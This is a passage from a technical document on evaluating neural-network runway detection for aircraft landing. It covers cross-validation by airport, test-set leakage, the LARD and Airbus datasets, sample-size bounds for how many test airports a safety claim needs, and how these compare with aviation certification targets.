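where σ² is the variance of the score at one airport and γ is the covariance between the scores at two airports. The usual calculation gives (σ² − γ)/K on average, which is too small by exactly γ.

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.05 with each other. The usual calculation then gives a standard error of about 2.6 points, but the true standard error is 3.4. If the correlation is 0.2, the calculated figure falls to 2.4 and the true one rises to 5.1.

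γ can't be determined from the scores alone. If the airports that the networks share happened to be unusually good training material, all 14 scores might improve by two points, but their standard deviation would stay the same because it depends only on the differences between them. Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no formula based on the scores is correct on average for every kind of data, even when each group holds a single example. Repeating the procedure with new groups doesn't help, because it reuses the same data. *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) also concludes that unbiased estimation is impossible for the usual average of test errors.

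The size of γ depends on the problem. In Bengio and Grandvalet's simulations, a simple regression model with 30 inputs learned from up to several hundred examples. With plenty of clean data, every training set led to nearly the same model, and γ contributed little to the variance. When they added a few extreme examples, γ contributed about as much as σ², even with around 20 examples per parameter. A network trained on 14 airports, one or two of them unusual, is probably closer to the case with extreme examples.

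γ can also be negative. An odd airport may score badly when the developer tests on it and improve the other 13 networks when they train on it. The usual standard error is then too large. With a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of −0.05, it comes to about 2.7 points, and the real one is 1.6. But with 14 airports γ can't fall below −σ²/13, while it can rise as high as σ². At that standard deviation, the usual figure can therefore be at most about 2.8 points too large but up to 10 points too small.

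A useful margin of error is still possible despite these results. O'Connell and Speiser prove that, under stated conditions, the distribution of the cross-validated average approaches a bell curve as the sample grows, and that a good estimate of its full variance then gives valid intervals. Fourteen airports is a small sample for such a result. A developer with 260 airports could divide them into ten separate groups of 26 and run the whole procedure within each. The ten averages would be independent, so their spread would correctly show how much such an average varies, although each would describe networks trained on only 25 airports.

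### One split, ten folds or one fold per airport

A fixed split avoids the problem. The developer sets some airports aside at the start, trains one network on the rest and tests it on those set aside. Once the network is fixed, its errors at different test airports are independent, so the ordinary standard error is valid. The score also applies to a network that can be used in flight. The drawback is that the test covers few airports.

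Testing by folds falls between the two. The developer divides the airports into, say, ten groups and leaves out one group at a time. The table compares the three designs for 115 airports, the number in the Airbus collection. Its figures are based on an assumed standard deviation of 10 points in scores between airports.

| Design | Networks to train | Training airports for each | Airports tested | Standard error if scores were independent | What the score describes |
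|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split, 10 test airports | 1 | 105 | 10 | 3.2 | The trained network |
| Ten folds | 10 | 103 or 104 | 115 | 0.9 | The recipe |
| Leave one airport out | 115 | 114 | 115 | 0.9 | The recipe |

The 0.9 figures are too low by an unknown amount because of γ, but folds will still usually estimate the recipe's average error more precisely than ten test airports can.

Leaving out one airport at a time gains little over ten folds when there are many airports. O'Connell and Speiser show that, to a first approximation, the variance doesn't depend on the number of folds, though under reasonable conditions leaving out single examples gives the smallest variance. Here that small gain would take 105 more training runs. Leaving out one airport at a time helps more with 14 airports, because two folds would leave only seven to train on, and the resulting networks would be worse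 than the final one. Daedalean's system averages four copies of its network, so leaving out each airport in turn would mean training 56 networks plus the final four. That may still cost less than flights to a few more airports.

Another option is to draw many random splits and average them. With J splits, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\tau$$

where σ_s² is the variance of the score from one split and τ is the covariance between two splits. More splits shrink the first term but never remove τ, because all of them draw on the same data. A common approximation sets τ to the test share times σ_s². With a fifth of the data held out, unlimited splitting would then be worth at most a test set five times as large.

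Eve and colleagues measured bigger gains, up to about 11 times after 20 splits, on tissue scans and language tasks. Their measure covers only the noise from limited test data, not the differences between trained networks, so it doesn't help a developer predict how one particular network will perform.

Folds are most useful for comparing designs. If a developer tests two designs at the same 115 airports, a difficult airport lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference. Fritsch and colleagues compared several ways of describing a runway line on the same ten test airports. The best scored 55.7 and the next best 53.0, with a standard deviation of about one point between training runs. Ten airports are too few to be sure that the order would hold at ten others.

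### How information about a test airport gets into training

A split by airport keeps a test airport's images out of the training set, but information about the airport can still reach the network in other ways.

Tuning is the most common way that held-out airports influence the reported result. A developer tries 20 settings, computes the leave-one-airport-out average for each, and reports the best. If all 20 were equally good and each average carried independent noise with a standard deviation of one point, the winner would look about 1.9 points better than it is. Stopping training when error at the held-out airport is lowest also makes the result look better than it is.

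The remedy is to treat tuning as part of the training procedure. Eve and colleagues point out that tuning does no harm if it uses only the training data. For each held-out airport, the developer would choose the settings by leaving out each of the remaining 13 airports in turn. With 20 settings, that takes 14 × 13 × 20, or 3,640, training runs. Reserving some airports for tuning takes fewer training runs. Fritsch and colleagues do this with ten validation airports that appear in neither the training set nor the test set.

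Public test sets have a slower version of the same problem. Even if each team looks at the test airports only once, the teams read one another's papers and build on whatever scored best. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the benchmarking of methods for unseen domains contradictory, because every evaluation uses the domain that is supposed to be unseen, though it accepts that researchers must track progress somehow. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) limits each method to 20 looks at the test domain when it allows tuning on that domain at all. It also mentions adding random noise to each reported score, which makes it harder to tune to the test data.

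*Moment Alignment* (2025) takes the opposite view. It considers choosing a model on data from the target domain more realistic, because people are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little of that data. That fits the air taxi company with six airfields, which can visit all of them, but not a manufacturer whose customers land at airports that nobody has checked.

Pretraining can also expose a network to the test airports, because developers usually take a network that someone else trained on a large general collection and adapt it to runways. Fritsch and colleagues start from a network pretrained on COCO Pose, a set of photographs of people with their body joints marked, which is unlikely to teach a network much about a particular airport. But a collection of hundreds of millions of web images probably includes many pictures of the world's busiest airports, so testing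 at those airports would overstate the network's performance at obscure airfields. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) starts from a network pretrained at that scale and evaluates it on two subsets of the test images, named for whether they fall inside or outside the pretraining. A runway developer could do something similar by comparing errors at famous and little-known test airports.

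Computer-generated images add another source of leakage between the training and test sets. Bougacha and colleagues store the aircraft's position, the airport and the time of day in a file, then have several image generators draw the same scene. A random split would put one generator's picture of a runway in the training set and another's picture from the same spot in the test set. They prevent this by splitting the images by airport.

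The shared scenes also make the collection less varied than its size suggests. It has about 420 images per airport, but the plan called for only 30 viewpoints per runway, or about 113 per airport. Each viewpoint can appear in up to five styles.

### The splits in three runway collections

The first public collection, LARD, appeared in 2023. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025), in *LARD*, describe a training set of 14,433 images generated with Google Earth Studio at 16 airports, about 450 per runway. They chose hundreds of images per runway because thousands would be so similar that networks might overfit, while a few dozen might miss unusual positions and require more hand-marking to reach a useful size.

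Ducoffe and colleagues' test set has 2,221 generated images from 40 airports that are absent from the training set, and 103 real images from 36 airports, which the team took from landing videos and labelled by hand. Some of the real images show five runways that are also in the training set. The team included these to test whether a network trained on generated images of a runway recognises the same runway in a real video. A single score for the real images therefore combines results on these runways with results at new airports.

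LARD 2.0 has about 110,000 images from five generators and reserves half of its airports for testing. The table compares the test sets. The last column uses the design effect with an assumed ρ of 0.1. The LARD 2.0 row assumes that the two halves of the airports have similar numbers of images.

| Test set | Training airports | Test images | Test airports | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
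| LARD, generated | 16 | 2,221 | 40 | 344 |
| LARD, real | 16 | 103 | 36 | 87 |
| LARD 2.0, generated | about 130 | about 55,000 | about 130 | about 1,270 |
| Airbus, real | 95 | 683 | 10 | 88 |

On this assumption, LARD's 103 real images provide about as much evidence as Airbus's 683, because they come from more than three times as many airports. The Airbus set has other advantages, since it includes night scenes, bad weather and runways partly out of view, and none of its test airports appear in training. It takes a separate calculation to find how small an error rate a given number of test airports could establish.

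Only LARD 2.0 has more than a hundred airports in both its training and test sets. Bougacha and colleagues started with the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped those with poor satellite imagery, which left 260. Because these are not a random sample of the world's airports, a good result on LARD 2.0 is weak evidence of how well a system would work at small airfields without radio beams, where a camera would be most useful.

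Their benchmark also shows how much a score depends on which runways count as correct answers. They define a cone of normal approach positions and a margin just outside it, then train one detector to find only runways that the aircraft is approaching from inside the cone and another to find those approached from the margin as well. When only runways approached from inside the cone count, the first detector has an average precision of 70 and the second 63. The second scores lower because every runway it finds from the margin counts as a false alarm. When those runways count as correct answers too, the first detector scores 65 and the second 69.

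A third rule gives a detector credit for finding runways in the margin but no penalty for missing them, and the scores are then 69 and 70. The test airports are the same under every rule, so scores from papers that use different rules could differ by several points for reasons unrelated to new airports.

Bougacha and colleagues also report a "leave-one-out" experiment, which leaves out an image generator rather than an airport. They train 11 detectors: five on images from one generator each, five on images from all generators but one, and one on images from all generators. The detector trained on all generators has the best average score. Among the single-generator detectors, the one trained on Google Earth Studio does best and the one trained on X-Plane does worst.

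This experiment is useful for deciding which generators to buy or combine. It measures how much a detector depends on one style of drawing, which matters when moving from generated to real images. But all 11 detectors use the same airport split, so the experiment can't show how results would change with different training airports, or how much worse detectors do at new airports than at familiar ones.

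### Choosing a network by leaving domains out

Leaving out airports can help a developer choose a training recipe as well as measure one, because a setting that works at held-out airports ought to work at new ones. Machine learning researchers have tested this approach on other kinds of images, where a domain may be a drawing style or a camera location.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed, with seven image collections, nine training methods and three ways of choosing settings. They trained 45,900 networks in all. For each collection they hid one domain as the final test and chose the settings with one of three rules:

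- Pooled validation keeps back a fifth of the images from every training domain and picks the settings that do best on them.
- Leave-one-domain-out selection trains on all the training domains but one, scores the result on the one left out, rotates, and picks the settings with the best average. It then retrains on all the training domains.
- The "oracle" picks the settings that do best on images from the hidden domain itself, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider a valid method for benchmarking.

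Plain training, which minimises average error over all the training images, had an average accuracy on hidden domains of 67.0% with pooled validation, 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out selection and 68.9% with the oracle. No specialised method beat plain training by more than one point under any of these three selection rules.

Most of the gap between the first two figures comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial collection in which the link between a handwritten digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. Accuracy there was 52.0% with pooled validation and 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out selection. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so holding out one for the final test and another for selection leaves only one to train on. Accuracy on the other six collections averages 69.5% and 68.7%, respectively.

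Pooled validation remains common. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), for example, holds out whole domains for its final tests but selects its networks using a fifth of the images from each training domain.

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether a more careful rule could do better. The rule keeps the 16 of 64 candidate settings with the best pooled validation scores, then picks the one whose scores on left-out domains are high and vary little. Zaveri developed the rule on two collections, froze it, and tested it on 14 domains from two others, one of animal photographs from different camera locations and one of car interiors.

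On average, the rule gained 0.1 percentage points over pooled validation, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0, so it could modestly help or modestly harm performance. It did better on five new domains and worse on nine, even though in all 14 cases it had picked settings that scored better on the left-out training domains.

Zaveri suggests several possible reasons. The training domains may not differ from one another in the way that matters in the new domain. Each trial network also trains on one domain fewer than the final network, which is a large change when there are only three. This handicap would be smaller with 14 airports, because with one hidden for the test, the trial networks would train on 12 and the final network on 13. Noise also matters. When Zaveri retrained the chosen networks from five random starts, the sign of the difference between the two rules changed from one start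 to another in 11 of the 14 cases.

These results concern choosing between settings, and a method can be poor at that while still giving a fair estimate of average error at a new airport. Pooled validation is also riskier with runway data than with DomainBed's photographs. If a developer holds out a random fifth of the frames from each airport, almost every one will have a near-duplicate in the training set, and the developer may end up choosing the settings that memorise best. Holding out whole approaches removes those near-duplicates, but a network can still score well by learning features specific to the training airports.

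## How many test airports a claim about unseen airports needs

The most direct evidence of how a network performs at unseen airports comes from testing the finished network at airports that nobody used to train, tune or choose it. The results at different airports are independent if the developer drew the airports independently. The developer then has to decide what counts as success at an airport and how many successes are enough.

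Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, consider the share of domains where a classifier's error rate exceeds a tolerable limit, τ. They prefer this measure to the average error because a classifier with an average error of 25% might be perfect on three quarters of the domains and wrong every time on the rest. For runways, an airport counts as failed if the network's error rate there is above τ, and γ is the share of failed airports in the target population.

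### A test with no failures

If a share γ of airports fail, a randomly drawn airport passes with probability 1 − γ, and K independently drawn airports all pass with probability (1 − γ)^K. A developer who sees K passes wants to conclude that γ is small. To keep the chance of being fooled by a lucky draw below δ, K must satisfy

$$(1-\gamma)^K \le \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad K \ \ge\ \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\gamma)}$$

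The table gives the number of airports needed for δ = 5% (95% confidence) and for a δ of one in ten million, which Balduzzi and colleagues used in the FAA report.

| Share of failed airports to rule out (γ) | Airports needed, δ = 5% | Airports needed, δ = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 153 |
| 5% | 59 | 315 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,604 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 16,111 |

At 95% confidence, K passes and no failures give an upper bound on γ of about 3/K. The number of airports needed grows slowly with confidence, since cutting the chance that the bound is wrong from one in 20 to one in ten million takes only about five times as many. It grows much faster as γ shrinks, because halving γ doubles the number of airports.

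Nuclear engineers call the same rule Wilks' formula. Germany's nuclear safety institute brought it into the field in the early 1990s, according to Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017), who use it in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* to interpret the worst value in a sample. In one case, engineers measured the radioactivity of 21 waste objects, and the formula showed with 95% confidence that at most 13.3% of all the objects were more radioactive than the worst of the 21. A runway developer can do the same and avoid arguments about where to set τ. After testing 59 airports, the developer reports the highest error rate among them and claims with 95% confidence that at most 5% of airports are worse.

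Even if no test airport fails, other airports may. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, which concerns a brain disease of sheep and goats, notes that if a survey designed to detect a disease in 10% of animals finds no cases, up to 10% of the population could still be infected. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes a thought experiment in which about one in 100 states of a simplified device seriously exceeds a safety limit. An analyst who checks 59 states at random will miss all the bad ones 55% of the time. The analyst's claim that fewer than 5% of states are bad is still true, but the purpose of safety analysis is to find those states.

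### When one or two airports fail

If k of the K airports fail, the developer looks for the value of γ at which k or fewer failures would have been a surprise, with probability δ:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{K}{j}\gamma^j(1-\gamma)^{K-j} = \delta$$

The solution is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which reduces to the zero-failure rule when k = 0. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) apply it in *CORE-RL* to control software that a buyer can test but not inspect. They reject the usual bell-curve formula, which is unreliable when failure rates are close to zero. With no failures, it gives a margin of error of zero.

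The rows below match the numbers of test airports in the Airbus collection, the generated part of LARD, and LARD 2.0. The entries show what a test on that many airports could establish at 95% confidence if zero, one or two of them failed.

| Test airports | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| 130 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 4.8% |

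With ten test airports, even a perfect result is consistent with failure at one airport in four. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate by more than half in every row of the table, because each bound is based on so few events.

A developer might still plan for a failure or two, since a zero-failure test also rejects many good systems. Suppose the network fails at only 1% of airports and the developer wants to show that γ is below 5%. The network will get through 59 airports without a failure only 55% of the time. A test of 93 airports that allows one failure supports the same claim, and the network would pass it 76% of the time. With 124 airports and two allowed failures, it would pass 87% of the time.

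The developer has to choose among these plans before flying. If a team plans for 59 airports, sees one failure, and then adds 34 more to try to pass the 93-airport test, it has given itself two chances to pass. A network that fails at exactly 5% of airports would pass this procedure 7.5% of the time, which is above the promised maximum of 5%.

If the network fails, engineers will want to fix it, and the repaired network will need a newly drawn set of test airports. A budget for 59 test airports therefore covers one attempt.

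### The average error over airports

If the claim is about the average error rate over airports instead of the share that fail, Hoeffding's inequality, with airports as the observations, gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2K)). At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.1 requires 150 airports, a margin of 0.05 requires 600, and a margin of 0.01 requires almost 15,000. These numbers are large because the inequality allows for the worst case, in which the network is perfect at some airports and useless at the others.

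If the measured error rates are close together, a bound that uses their variance can be tighter. With s² as the sample variance of the K error rates, the empirical Bernstein inequality gives a margin of

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{K}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(K-1)}$$

The second term accounts for estimating the variance from the same airports. It shrinks in proportion to 1/K, faster than Hoeffding's margin, but it is large when K is small. At 95% confidence, the variance-based bound is tighter than Hoeffding's only with at least 52 airports, even if every airport has the same error rate. If the standard deviation between airports is 5 points, the minimum rises to 65.

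The zero-failure rule also bounds the average error rate. If the worst tested airport has an error rate of M, at most a share γ of airports are worse, and none can be worse than 100%, so the average is at most γ + (1 − γ)M. The table compares the three methods for a network with an average error rate of 1%, a standard deviation between airports of 0.5 percentage points, and an error rate of 2% at the worst tested airport.

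| Test airports | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Worst tested airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20.4% | 23.3% | 9.1% |
| 130 | 11.7% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| 600 | 6.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

For a network that does well everywhere, the error rate at the worst test airport gives the best bound until several hundred airports have been tested. This comparison assumes that the developer knows the error rate at each tested airport accurately.

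Other variance-based methods appear to support stronger claims from small samples but are riskier. One classical inequality bounds the share of values above a threshold using only the mean and standard deviation. For the same network, with τ at 5%, it would put γ at no more than 1.5%, even if the estimates came from only ten airports. Blatman and colleagues tested such inequalities on samples of ten from a skewed distribution with 5% of its values above the threshold. The classical inequality gave a risk figure below the true 5% in 2% of samples, and two sharper versions did so in 16% and 22%. Assuming a bell curve gave too low a figure in 68% of samples. Airport error rates are probably skewed too, with many small values and a few large ones. A sample that contains none of the large ones will have a small standard deviation, so these inequalities will give a low risk figure.

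### How many approaches each airport needs

The zero-failure rule assumes that the developer can tell whether an airport passed. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, also reduce each domain to a pass or a fail, and their main results in effect assume unlimited data from each domain. Flight tests provide very little data from each airport. The ten test airports of Fritsch and colleagues contributed 38 approaches, or about four each. If the guidance stayed within tolerance on all four approaches at one airport, that would rule out only failure rates above 53% there.

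Animal health surveys have the same difficulty, since inspectors can test only a few animals in each herd. They describe it with a quantity called herd sensitivity, which *A meta-analysis-guided sampling plan*, about livestock diseases in India, defines as the probability that an infected herd yields at least one positive test. The runway version is the chance that a failed airport shows at least one failed approach. If τ is the highest tolerable share of failed approaches and the crew flies A independent approaches, that chance is at least

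$$h = 1-(1-\tau)^A$$

The share of airports that fail and also reveal it is then at least γh, which replaces γ in the zero-failure rule:

$$K \ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\gamma h)}$$

The next table applies this with τ = 10%, γ = 5% and 95% confidence. The flying time assumes three hours to reach each airport and nine minutes per approach, as in the earlier example.

| Approaches per airport | Chance of exposing a failed airport | Airports needed | Approaches in all | Flying hours |
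|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 598 | 598 | 1,884 |
| 5 | 41% | 145 | 725 | 544 |
| 15 | 79% | 74 | 1,110 | 389 |
| 29 | 95% | 62 | 1,798 | 456 |

Flying one approach per airport requires the fewest approaches in total but by far the most travel. Around 15 approaches per airport is cheapest here, and beyond that, extra approaches barely reduce the number of airports needed. Spreading the approaches over several days would make them closer to independent but cost more.

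These figures are for the hardest case, where every failed airport exceeds τ only slightly. If the guidance fails on every approach to an airport, the first test approach there is enough to reveal the problem.

Requiring no failed approaches is strict, though. A network needs a failure rate below about one approach in 1,600 to have an even chance of completing all 1,110 without an error, although τ allows one in ten. A developer who expects occasional failures would have to allow one or two at each airport, and fly more approaches at each so that an airport where the network fails too often doesn't pass.

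*Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids*, which plans a survey of a fatal disease of deer, uses this design. Each country picks up to 100 areas at random, enough to detect the disease if it is present in 3% of them, and tests 30 animals in each, enough to detect it if 10% of the animals there are infected. According to the plan, the 3,000 animals together are enough to detect an overall infection rate of 0.1%. All three figures are at 95% confidence. The 0.1% figure comes from applying the zero-failure rule to individual animals, so it holds if infected animals are scattered evenly. If they were concentrated in 1% of areas, with 10% of animals infected in each, the survey would find a case only 62% of the time. A developer who flew 30 approaches at each of 100 airports and quoted a bound based on 3,000 approaches would likewise be assuming that failures are spread evenly across airports.

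### Drawing the airports at random

All of these bounds depend on how the developer chose the airports. GS and colleagues can make their trials independent by resetting their simulator to a fresh random state before each one. No developer can reset the real world, so independence has to come from selecting the airports at random. *Design-Based Approach for Analysing Survey Data in Veterinary Research* describes how surveyors of dairy herds pick their sample at random from a list of every herd in the region. They then don't have to assume anything about how herds resemble one another, because the randomness comes from the selection.

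The runway equivalent is to list every airport the claim covers, draw K of them at random, and fly to all K, however inconvenient they are. Existing runway collections instead use airfields near the developers' offices, airfields in places with good flying weather, or, in the case of LARD 2.0, rendered images of busy airports that have good satellite pictures.

Bougacha and colleagues also discarded individual images during quality control, some for reasons that may be related to how hard a runway is to find. They removed images with badly degraded or missing runway markings, and images whose planned camera position was inside a hillside. A flaw in the satellite picture is a good reason to drop an image, but real airports also have faded markings and nearby hills, so a test set without them is probably easier than the population.

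If a fifth of eligible airports had no chance of selection, 59 clean results provide no evidence about that fifth. In the worst case, all of that fifth counts toward γ, so the bound on γ for the whole population is 0.8 × 5% + 20%, or 24%. Testing more of the accessible airports can't bring the bound below 20%.

Refusals raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer draws 62 airports and three won't allow test flights. Replacing them with three nearby airfields that do could bias the sample, because the airports that refuse may be unusual, with heavy traffic or difficult terrain. Counting the three as failures is safe, but raises the bound from about 5% to 12%. The developer could also limit the claim to airports that permit test flights, if it can identify them in advance.

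Airports in the same country also often resemble each other. One authority sets the rules for markings and inspects the runways, and the same contractors may paint many of them. Testing 60 airports in six countries therefore provides less evidence than testing 60 drawn independently from around the world. If pass-or-fail results within a country had a correlation of 0.1, the 60 airports would be worth about 32 independent ones, and a test with no failures would bound γ at roughly 9% instead of 4.9%. If the airports where perception fails are all in countries the developer never visited, the test can't include any of them.

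Testing at randomly chosen airports costs much less with rendered images, because a developer can render a remote airstrip as easily as a Paris airport. A developer could render 299 randomly chosen airports and fly to a random 59 of them. The larger sample would show whether perception does worse at some kinds of airport, and the flights would check whether the rendered results hold in reality. Poor satellite coverage would still exclude some airports.

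### Counting by airport or by landing

Sampling every airport with equal probability supports a claim about the share of airports where runway perception works. Passengers and insurers may care more about the share of landings, which can be very different. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 eligible airports are busy and handle 80% of the landings, and that perception fails at 50 airports. Those 50 account for about 1% of landings if they are all small and 40% if they are all busy.

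To bound the share of landings at failed airports, the developer draws airports with probability proportional to their number of landings. The arithmetic stays the same, so 59 clean draws show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of landings take place at failed airports. A busy airport that comes up twice counts as two draws, but the crew needs to visit it only once.

Weighting airports by landings or weighting them equally changes which runways the test covers. Bougacha and colleagues report that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, so for airliners a draw weighted by landings would mostly test whether the system can pick out the right runway from several. Daedalean's system had trouble with this at Vero Beach. An equally weighted draw would include many more small airfields with one runway. A manufacturer whose customers are private pilots would need landing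 figures for private aircraft, which small airfields without control towers may not record.

Neither weighting protects everyone. A pilot based at a small airfield gains little from knowing that 95% of the world's landings take place at airports where the system works. A regulator could reasonably ask for a claim under each weighting. Two separate samples of 59 airports would be enough, and some airports would probably appear in both.

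### When the list of eligible airports is finite

The zero-failure rule treats the target population as endless, but a real list of eligible airports might have 1,000 entries. Each clean test then also removes one airport from the unknown part of the list. If D of N airports fail and the developer tests K different ones, the chance of missing all D is

$$\frac{\binom{N-D}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes a version of this calculation that vets use for herds of known size and that also accounts for tests that give wrong results. The table below assumes that the developer judges each airport correctly.

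| Failed airports to rule out, of 1,000 | Share | Airports needed, endless population | Airports needed, list of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 10% | 29 | 29 |
| 50 or more | 5% | 59 | 57 |
| 10 or more | 1% | 299 | 258 |
| 1 or more | 0.1% | 2,995 | 950 |

The correction matters only when the sample is a large part of the list. To rule out failure at 5% of airports, an operator needs 57 test airports instead of 59 if the list has 1,000 airports, and 45 if it has 100.

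In the last row, 50 airports are still untested after 950 clean tests, and any one of them might be the bad one. It is then simpler to drop those 50 from the claim, which makes it a claim about listed airports.

For an average, the equivalent correction multiplies the sampling variance by about 1 − K/N. With 150 of 1,000 airports tested, the correction reduces the standard error by only 8%.

### Aviation's failure-rate targets

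Airliner certification uses much smaller numbers than these. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the rule for aircraft systems, effective 26 September 2024, and brought it closer to the European one. The accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives an acceptable average probability per flight hour for each severity of failure. The last column shows how many airports without a failure it would take to bound γ at the same number.

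| Severity of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude | Airports needed for the same γ |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 2,995 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | about 300,000 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | about 30 million |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion |

The world has only some tens of thousands of airports. The comparison is rough, because γ is a share of airports and the targets are rates per hour. The two would measure the same thing if flights lasted an hour, γ were weighted by landings, and the guidance failed on every landing at a failed airport. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the strictest target as a budget of one fatal accident in ten million flight hours from all systems together, divided among about 100 failures that could each cause one.

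This target is so strict that even one small airport where the guidance is always wrong would cause a fleet to miss it. An airport that receives 100 of a fleet's ten million landings a year would by itself account for wrong guidance on one in 100,000 of the fleet's landings, 10,000 times the catastrophic limit.

Counting images instead of airports would also fall short, so this is not a reason to reject airports as the unit. A test with no errors on a million independent images bounds the error rate at about three in a million. No feasible test, in any unit, could directly show a rate of one in a billion.

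Certification doesn't require such a test. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex, integrated systems may be impossible, and lets applicants control design errors through a disciplined development process, which must be stricter when a malfunction could do more harm. It generally doesn't accept a calculation alone as enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable, and it requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. If one wrong output from a neural network could cause a crash, with nothing else to catch it, the landing system would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, however many airports the developer had tested.

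Most of the reduction in risk therefore has to come from outside the perception system. Suppose that a landing-weighted test of 59 airports bounds wrong guidance at 5% of landings, and that a monitor misses at most one wrong output in 100. Wrong guidance then reaches the pilot on at most one landing in 2,000. For a system that advises a pilot who can see the runway, the target for a major failure is 10⁻⁵, so the pilot has to catch at least 49 in 50 of the errors the monitor misses. For an aircraft that lands itself, the target is 10⁻⁹, so a further safeguard would have to miss no more than two in a million of those errors.

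These multiplications are valid only if each safeguard's chance of missing an error is measured on the errors that got past the previous one. The FAA tells applicants to consider multiple failures that share a cause, and an unfamiliar airport could be such a cause. Daedalean's uncertainty estimates grew too little on unfamiliar runways, so a monitor that relied on them would be weakest at the airports where it is needed most. A cross-check against satellite navigation doesn't depend on what the runway looks like, so its errors should be more independent of the network's, but it can't help when the camera is being used because satellite signals are lost.

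The claim that the monitor misses at most one in 100 wrong outputs also needs evidence. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 299 wrong outputs, all caught, and if misses depend on the airport, those outputs should come from 299 different airports. A good network produces too few errors for this test. Engineers could create more by feeding the system false runway widths or by running a deliberately undertrained network at new airports, but a monitor that catches artificial errors may still miss natural ones.

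Crew error is harder to quantify, and the FAA says that calculating its probability isn't currently feasible. It instead asks applicants to verify that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can act in time. If so, and if the workload is reasonable, the analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly. This covers only failures that trigger a warning. The wrong runway width at Vero Beach would not have triggered one, because the system had no sign of a problem. A pilot would have had to notice the discrepancy by looking out of the window.

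EASA's guidance for machine learning has a chapter on reducing the remaining safety risk, separate from its chapter on learning assurance, so it also calls for more than the network's own test results. A developer can combine the two kinds of evidence by counting an airport as failed only when wrong guidance gets past the monitor and the cross-checks. The same 59 randomly drawn airports then test the whole system, including for failures with a common cause. The bound is still 5%, but it now applies to the share of airports where wrong guidance reaches the pilot.

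## How many training airports learning theory asks for

The 59-airport test works because the developer finishes the network before drawing the airports. Training picks whichever network does best at the 95 training airports, so a good score at all 95 may reflect the picking as much as the network. This weakens the cheaper argument, which skips the test flights and infers from the training scores that the network should do well elsewhere.

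Suppose that training chooses among M candidate networks and keeps one that passes at all K training airports. A candidate that fails at more than a share γ of all airports passes at K random ones with probability at most (1 − γ)^K. The chance that at least one such candidate gets through is at most M times that, and keeping it below δ requires

$$K \ \ge\ \frac{\ln (M/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\gamma)}$$

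With γ and δ at 5%, this gives the familiar 59 airports for a single candidate, 194 for a thousand and 328 for a million. The number grows slowly, but real networks have far more than a million possible versions. One copy of Daedalean's network has 2.25 million parameters, so at 32 bits each there are 2^72,000,000 possible versions, and the formula requires nearly a billion airports. Most of those versions behave almost identically, so M greatly overstates how much freedom training has, and learning theorists look for a better measure.

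### Drawing airports, then images

Theorists call the problem domain generalization. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022) traces the usual model to Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011). In their example, a machine measures the cells in a patient's sample, and software has to recognise the lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell. Each patient is a domain, and the software has to work on patients who supplied no training data.

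For runways, the model assumes that the developer draws K airports at random from a distribution over airports, then draws m images at random at each. After training, the system is used at new airports from the same distribution. The earlier formula for the variance of an average error used the same two draws, but it applied to one network that was already fixed, whereas a bound on training has to hold for every network that training might have picked.

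### The bound, term by term

The clearest bound appears in an earlier version of the same paper. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every network f in the class satisfies

$$E_{\text{new}}(f) \le E_{\text{meas}}(f) + 2R_{Km} + 2R_{K} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2Km}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2K}}$$

The class is the set of networks that the chosen design and training limits allow. Here the developer measures E_meas on the training images, and E_new covers all airports.

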